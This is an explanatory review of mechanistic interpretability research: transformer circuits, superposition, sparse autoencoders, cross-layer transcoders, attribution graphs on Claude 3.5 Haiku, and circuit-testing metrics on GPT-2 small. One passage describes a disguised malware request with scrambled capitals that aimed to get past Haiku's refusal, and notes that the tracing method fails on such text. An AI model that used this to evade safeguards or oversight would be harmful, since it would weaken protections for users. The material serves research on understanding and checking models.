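# Evidence for interpretable circuits in frontier language models: honesty, goals and instruction following

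## What is a circuit, and what would show that a model has one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It mostly studies large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it. Training produces billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this work with behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

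A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts, and the connections among them, that together produce a specified behaviour. Researchers have proposed circuits for tasks as simple as naming a state capital. They would also like to use circuits to answer more important questions, such as whether a model detects that it is stating a falsehood, or how it follows an instruction. The evidence needed to show that a model has a circuit depends on how the models work.

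### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's vector then passes through every layer, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The numbers a model computes while processing a given text are its activations, as opposed to its weights, which training has fixed.

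The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer contains many heads working in parallel, and a head moves information between positions: it scores the current position and the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there to the current position's stream. That is how the word "bridge" can come to carry the information that "Golden Gate" stood before it. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone. It expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result again. The entries of that wide middle vector are the neurons. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $L$ is a plain sum,

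$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because the stream is a sum, one can ask how much a single head or layer contributed to an answer. The paper also points out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So no single coordinate of the stream has a meaning by itself.

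### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

MLP neurons look more promising, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but most neurons in language models do not. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neurons that Geva and colleagues examined in a small model in 2020 responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated triggers polysemantic.

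The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks trained on artificial data. A network was trained to compress a vector $x$ of independent features into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then recover it as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. When there were five features and two dimensions, and the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When features were rarely active, it stored more than two, along directions that were not perpendicular. This overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference does little harm if features seldom occur together, because the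 ReLU can cut off small values. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions.

Whether large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. "Toy Models of Superposition" called it very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues cite later work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each feature to have its own.

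If superposition is roughly right, the thing to look for is a direction in activation space, and only a few of the many meaningful directions should be active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits this. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$; its decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. Training minimises

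$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

which penalises poor reconstruction and, with a weight of $\lambda$, penalises having many active entries in $z$. Nobody supplies the concepts. Researchers afterwards look at the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts the best-known result in detail. Templeton and colleagues found an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic, March 2024) that was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The feature reached its highest activity only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that its physical form was the bridge.

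Some SAE features deserve less confidence than this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, so a low training loss does not show that an SAE has recovered the model's own concepts. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting a known property.

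### Direction, feature and circuit: the Dallas example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin".

Any vector with the right number of entries defines a direction, but most directions have no recognisable meaning. A feature is usually a direction, though some features have a more complicated shape, and it tends to be active along with one recognisable concept, here Texas. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a path through connected features or components. In this example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital",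 activate features that promote the word "Austin".

A Texas feature would not be enough to establish that the model goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together, so the model might have gone directly from one to the other, with the Texas feature active but contributing nothing. Lindsey and colleagues derived the two-step route from an attribution graph (a diagram of which features influenced which), then tested it by intervening in the model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it output things that are not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it output "Sacramento". These interventions showed that the model used the two-step route, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

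The formal definition treats a model's whole computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and flows of information as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit explains a task faithfully if the model behaves the same way on that task after researchers knock out everything outside the circuit.

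### Presence, effect and path

Researchers can make three increasingly strong claims about a model's internals: that the model contains some information, that this information affects the output, and that they know the path by which it does so. Much confusion comes from treating one of these claims as another.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a property. Researchers collect activations $h$ from texts with and without the property and fit a direction $w$ so that the score $w^{\top}h$ separates the two groups. If the score also separates new texts, the activations contain information about the property or something correlated with it. A probe can score well merely by memorising which words belong to which group, so researchers compare it with control probes fitted to random labels, a practice that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language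 Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Networks also encode information they do not need for their task, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found for linguistic properties in sentence representations.

Showing an effect requires changing the activations. Steering adds a vector to them, $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes a component or replaces its value with zero or an average. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. If copying one from a sentence about Oakland changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the answer depended on something in that activation.

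Detecting a concept in a model's activations does not show that it affects the model's output. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, holding constant the disturbance each direction caused on unrelated text. At the layer they had chosen in advance, the direction that detected a concept best differed from the one that steered best, for both concepts in all three models. A good probe tilts away from the line between the two group averages to avoid directions in which texts of the same group vary a lot, whereas steering worked better close to that line. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best directions for detecting and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

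*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) gives a starker example, using medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected these failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common class. None of the 29 steering methods tested improved the answers. The information still mattered, because erasing it lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures did not lower it. Liu takes this to mean that the signal is entangled with the computation that produces correct answers.

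Interventions can also mislead. If a researcher deletes a probe's direction and the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may still need the information that the probe detected. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that the deletion leaves this information in place, where a newly fitted probe can find it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed whole subspaces associated with the language of a text, and a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Interventions that do change behavior need controls too. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue in the prompt changed a model's decisions and a direction for that cue seemed to change them as well, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect.

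Changing a model's output also does not show how the model normally produces it. A vector that reliably makes a model more honest lets researchers influence its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that this does not show that the model contains an honesty variable which its ordinary computation uses, because the vector may blend several concepts or affect the output by a route that the model never takes unaided. The Golden Gate experiment has the same limit. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum clearly changes the output, but this is little evidence of how the model answers an ordinary question about bridges. Patching has a related limit. If changing one set of components is enough to change the answer, changing another set may also be enough, and neither set may be necessary.

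Joshi and colleagues rank evidence on a different scale, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what the same input would have produced had one activation been different). Circuit discovery reaches only intervention, because ablating a proposed circuit shows that it matters on the prompts tested but not that it is the only mechanism. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

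Even a well-tested circuit explains only part of what a model does. The usual search takes a set of prompts for a task and returns one circuit, so it will not reveal when the model solves the task in two ways. Most methods also explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, but a lie or a plan usually spans many tokens.

### Honesty, goals and instructions as things to look for

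Honesty tracking would be an internal state that varies with whether a statement agrees with what the model itself represents as true. A state that seems to track honesty may instead track topic or style. If the dishonest examples are all role-played swindlers and the honest ones are encyclopaedia sentences, a probe may have learned to detect role-play. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment, which the method they discuss cannot distinguish from topic when the two always change together in the data. A fair test needs the same sentence to be honest in one context and dishonest in another. It also needs an intervention, because a probe may flag deception where there is none.

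A goal representation would be a state that stands for an outcome not yet reached and shapes the steps towards it. Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". The model might have produced "rabbit" by word association at the last moment, because it rhymes and is associated with carrots. To count as a goal, "rabbit" would have to be active before the second line begins and influence the words that lead up to it.

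Instruction following would require an internal state that represents the requested task and determines how the model handles material it has not seen before. Much of what looks like instruction following could be copying. Small models in 2021 already contained induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. A prompt with an instruction and several worked examples gives these heads plenty to repeat. Copying is a much poorer explanation if the model follows opposite instructions for the same material and the words of the instructions do not appear in the answer.

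The evidence comes from models of very different sizes and dates. The 2021 framework is based on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and the superposition experiments used even smaller networks. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku were commercial products of 2024. Lindsey and colleagues could call Haiku a frontier model in March 2025, but it no longer is one. Much of the careful work on probes and steering uses open-weight models of around 8 billion parameters. How well results generalize from one model to another is unsettled. Barez and colleagues find support for the idea that similar algorithms recur across models, but less for the idea that the internal representations match. Finding a circuit in one model is therefore a reason to look for it in another, but it has to be tested again there.

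## How are circuits traced in a large production model?

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the other paper, which is the source of the Dallas result. The researchers choose one prompt and one output token, then work backwards to the features that led to that token. They do this in a substitute model that is easier to read than the original, so their findings are hypotheses about Haiku until they test them on Haiku itself.

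### A second network that imitates the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's activations, but it is awkward for tracing how one feature affects another. Features in one layer affect those in the next through an MLP, which is nonlinear, so each feature's effect depends on what else is active. To get around this, researchers train a transcoder to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so that it stands in for the MLP's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already traced circuits this way.

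Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to many layers. The features belonging to layer $\ell$ read the residual stream there:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}).$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the direction one feature responds to, and $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ as

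$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where the decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns the activations of features at layer $\ell'$ into a contribution at layer $\ell$. The sum includes all earlier layers, so a feature that reads at layer 3 can write at layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

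The first term penalises differences between the estimate and the MLP's real output $y^{\ell}$ over all $L$ layers. The second penalises feature activity. Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined together, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $c$ sets how fast it levels off. Because tanh never exceeds one, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to use fewer features.

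A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to many layers, produces shorter diagrams than transcoders trained separately for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The CLT diagram is much easier to read, but it hides Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another in the per-layer diagram. If the original model also relies on this reinforcement, the CLT diagram misrepresents how the model works.

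The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A CLT with 10 million features for the research model had an average of 88 active on each token and an error of about 11.5%. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

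### From a substitute model to a graph of one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of every MLP output and keeps the original attention layers. Its errors accumulate because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. In the 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure is for the research model, not Haiku, whose CLT had a higher reconstruction error.

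The substitute model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is unreliable for explaining why the original gave a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between its MLP output and the CLT's estimate at every layer and token, and add that difference back as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier positions) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations.

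The local replacement model now reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match even if the CLT is useless, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Freezing makes the direct interactions between features linear, so the influence of one on another is a definite number. The attribution graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge weight is

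$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The source's activation is $a_s$. The vector $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads. The Jacobian matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ gives the change in the residual stream at the target caused by a small change at the source. The triangle means that MLP outputs, attention patterns and rescaling stay fixed, which leaves only the routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edge is large when the source is strongly active and what it writes, once carried to the target's position, points in the direction the target reads. All the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so they show how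 much of a Texas feature's activity came from "Dallas".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, $M^2$ contains the influence of two-step paths, $M^3$ that of three-step paths, and the total is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I,$$

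where $I$ is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves one edge in about 500. By the researchers' own account the thresholds are arbitrary. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger.

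### Labels and supernodes

Working by hand, researchers then label each feature based on the texts on which it is active and the tokens it promotes, and combine features with similar roles into a supernode. The graph for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" contained three features for the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

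Researchers need supernodes, or groups of related features, because CLT features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became even narrower as the CLT grew. Automatic clustering did not produce all the groups they needed.

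The simple published diagrams depend a good deal on judgement. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not regroup features to fit the result, but they could still mislabel a feature. They could check a label completely only in arithmetic, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that a feature they had labelled as representing any sum ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels such as "harmful request" have no comparable check.

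### The Dallas graph and its tests

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains more than the two-step route through Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed a "say a capital" supernode, which promotes the names of capitals in general. This supernode and the Texas features then feed the features that promote "Austin", and both also connect directly to the output.

The full graph is messier. One feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in Texas, though law has no obvious bearing on the question. Another feature, in the later layers, is active where "Austin" is a likely output and makes it less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they do not know.

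The researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas group reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" group reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. These results would be expected if the model computes the state and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

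To produce "Sacramento", Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features, which they took from a graph of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping in a place that was not a US state required activating the new features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

How much these tests prove depends on how the researchers ran them. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and adding its vector at each one could count its effect twice, because a later layer's output may already reflect the change to an earlier one. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold the outputs at those values. The model then computes the remaining layers from there. The researchers also keep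 the attention patterns fixed, so the test cannot show any effect that depends on an attention head attending to different tokens.

Under these conditions, some of the graph's predictions are guaranteed to hold. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas and the Texas features lie inside the patched range, reducing the Dallas features necessarily reduces the Texas features. Later effects are more informative, especially changes in the model's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence than the fall in the Texas features. The method can still overstate the effects somewhat, because the researchers usually try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. They also often have to push features well below zero, or far above their usual level, before the answer changes. They think this is because an intervention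 affects only part of the mechanism.

The sum 36+59 shows how a test can support the outline of a circuit without confirming its details. The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The size was about right, and the last digit was 8, as if Haiku had added the remaining 9 to itself to get 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6+6, but Haiku answered 91.

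### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, without having measured it formally, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they write that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head fetched it from there. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph only connects the first "Sally" to the answer. Researchers had explained this kind of copying, which induction heads do, in much smaller models years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could count as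 a step backwards on such a prompt. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B among the options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Graphs also include only active features, but sometimes a behavior occurs because a feature is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. It answers a question about Michael Jordan because those features are inactive, so a standard graph leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. That works if one already has an idea of what to compare, but one attraction of the method was that it didn't require a hypothesis in advance.

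Error nodes have no label and no inputs, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one test, a user asked Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. They were not surprised, because the CLT had been trained on little text like this. Failing on unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to get round a model's safeguards write such text on purpose. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

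Each graph describes one prompt. The CLT also has weights between features that are the same for every prompt and could in principle describe a circuit in general. But millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have strong connections although they are never active together. The weights made sense when Ameisen and colleagues restricted them to features used in addition, but were mostly hard to interpret otherwise. For any graph, the CLT may also produce the right MLP outputs by a different mechanism from the model's own. The researchers predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

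### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the cases that had failed. Their method breaks down the relevance scores from which a head computes its attention weights. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the looking (the query) and $x_k$ the stream at the position it might look at (the key), the score is in the simplest case

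$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Each stream is approximately a sum of features, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, with activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term $a_i a_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK} v_j$ for every pair of features. The largest terms show which combination of features made the head attend.

It is also necessary to know which heads carried a given edge. With transcoders this is hard to compute, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

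$$a_s a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where the matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what the head copies and writes, and the last factor is the attention it pays from position $p_t$ to position $p_s$. In exchange they gave up the linear treatment of MLPs that was the reason for using transcoders, and attributions through those layers may now hold only very close to the prompt in question.

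The researchers used the new method to trace how Haiku repeats "Sally" after a second "Aunt". One set of heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what those heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. This required changing roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads take over when one stops attending.

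For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that tend to attend to whatever carries a "correct answer" feature, and more so when the context calls for choosing an option. Moving that feature from one option to another changed Haiku's choice. They could not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the traced path ended in error nodes.

Using this method, Kamath and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour matched and others if it did not. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear sign that Haiku recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the one in the question. The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. These results suggest that Haiku can check an answer without first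 producing its own, but two kinds of question are too few to show that it has a general mechanism for checking statements.

A score only partly explains why a head attends to a position, because positions compete for the head's attention, and the researchers still have to look by hand for whatever kept the other positions' scores lower. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for small subspaces in which the features of queries and keys align to produce high scores. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the simpler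 circuits belong to the retrained model, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

### Open tools

In May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source version of the method, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The release included examples from two open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have about 2 billion and 1 billion parameters. It also let people make graphs on a website, Neuronpedia, without writing code. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present the underlying software library in *circuit-tracer*. The library brings together tools, previously spread across several packages, for finding, displaying and testing circuits.

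*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that by August users could intervene on features from the website and trace Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tracing tool from the OpenMOSS project that also covers attention. Other groups have applied the method to different questions. For instance, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds local replacement models with error terms and frozen attention, and prunes the graphs to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

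Researchers may be able to do without the replacement network. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model's own neurons, with weak activations ignored, did much worse than their CLT on measures of interpretability and completeness. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used a better way of estimating each neuron's importance and found that, on four subject-verb agreement tasks in a Llama 3 model, circuits made of neurons were about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Grammar is a narrow test, and a short list of neurons is of limited use if each has several unrelated meanings. Still, neurons are part of the model, so a circuit built from them needs no error nodes to make up for a transcoder's mistakes.

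## How is a claimed circuit tested?

An attribution graph or a list of attention heads is a hypothesis about which parts of a model produce an answer. Researchers test it by removing or replacing parts of the model and measuring how the answer changes. They developed most of these tests on models far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, especially on one circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

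### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is the indirect object, "Mary". They built the sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

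The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads and three main steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Those later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

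Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer with a technique called path patching. They replaced what a head sends along one route with what it sends there when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and left the head's other routes unchanged. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered. They also checked what the heads do by passing a name through a name mover's weights. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

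When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, although these heads do not normally do the copying. Removing a component can therefore change how the rest of the model works, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing before.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

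Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without a set of components $K$. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after they knock out everything outside $C$.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the GPT-2 circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is why people often describe the circuit as 87% faithful.

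A circuit is complete if it contains all the components the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove some of the circuit's components, $K$, from both the circuit and the whole model, and compute the incompleteness score,

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|,$$

which should stay close to zero whichever components they choose. Damage to the circuit should affect its performance about as much as the same damage affects the whole model. If the model does much better, it has another route that the circuit leaves out.

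A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For every component $v$ in it, there should be some set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a useful component may seem useless while its backup is still working.

A circuit can pass one test and fail another. Suppose, for example, that a model has three heads, A, B and D. Either A or B is enough to give a logit difference of 4, D does nothing, and removing both A and B reduces the difference to 0.

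| Invented circuit | Faithfulness gap | Highest incompleteness score | Lowest minimality score, choosing the best $K$ for each head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 4 (fails) | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 (fails) |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes A, the circuit that contains only A has nothing left, while the whole model still gets 4 by using B. The circuit with all three heads is complete but includes D, which isn't needed.

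The real circuit had a similar problem with completeness. It has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores, but a search for the worst case found subsets with scores up to 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. This circuit was more faithful, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete.

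Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, and the model then scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the general account without relying on any ablation, although they admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result is also little evidence about the MLP layers, which they left in place while testing the circuit. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

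### What replaces a removed component

When researchers remove a component, they have to replace its output with something, because later layers read from it. They can use zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or its output on another prompt (resample ablation). Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Mean and resample ablation keep the information that the prompts share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that a name should come next.

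Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the choice of ablation method can greatly change a circuit's score. They reviewed seven earlier studies, no two of which had used the same method. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit, which Wang and colleagues had specified as a set of connections between heads but had tested by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

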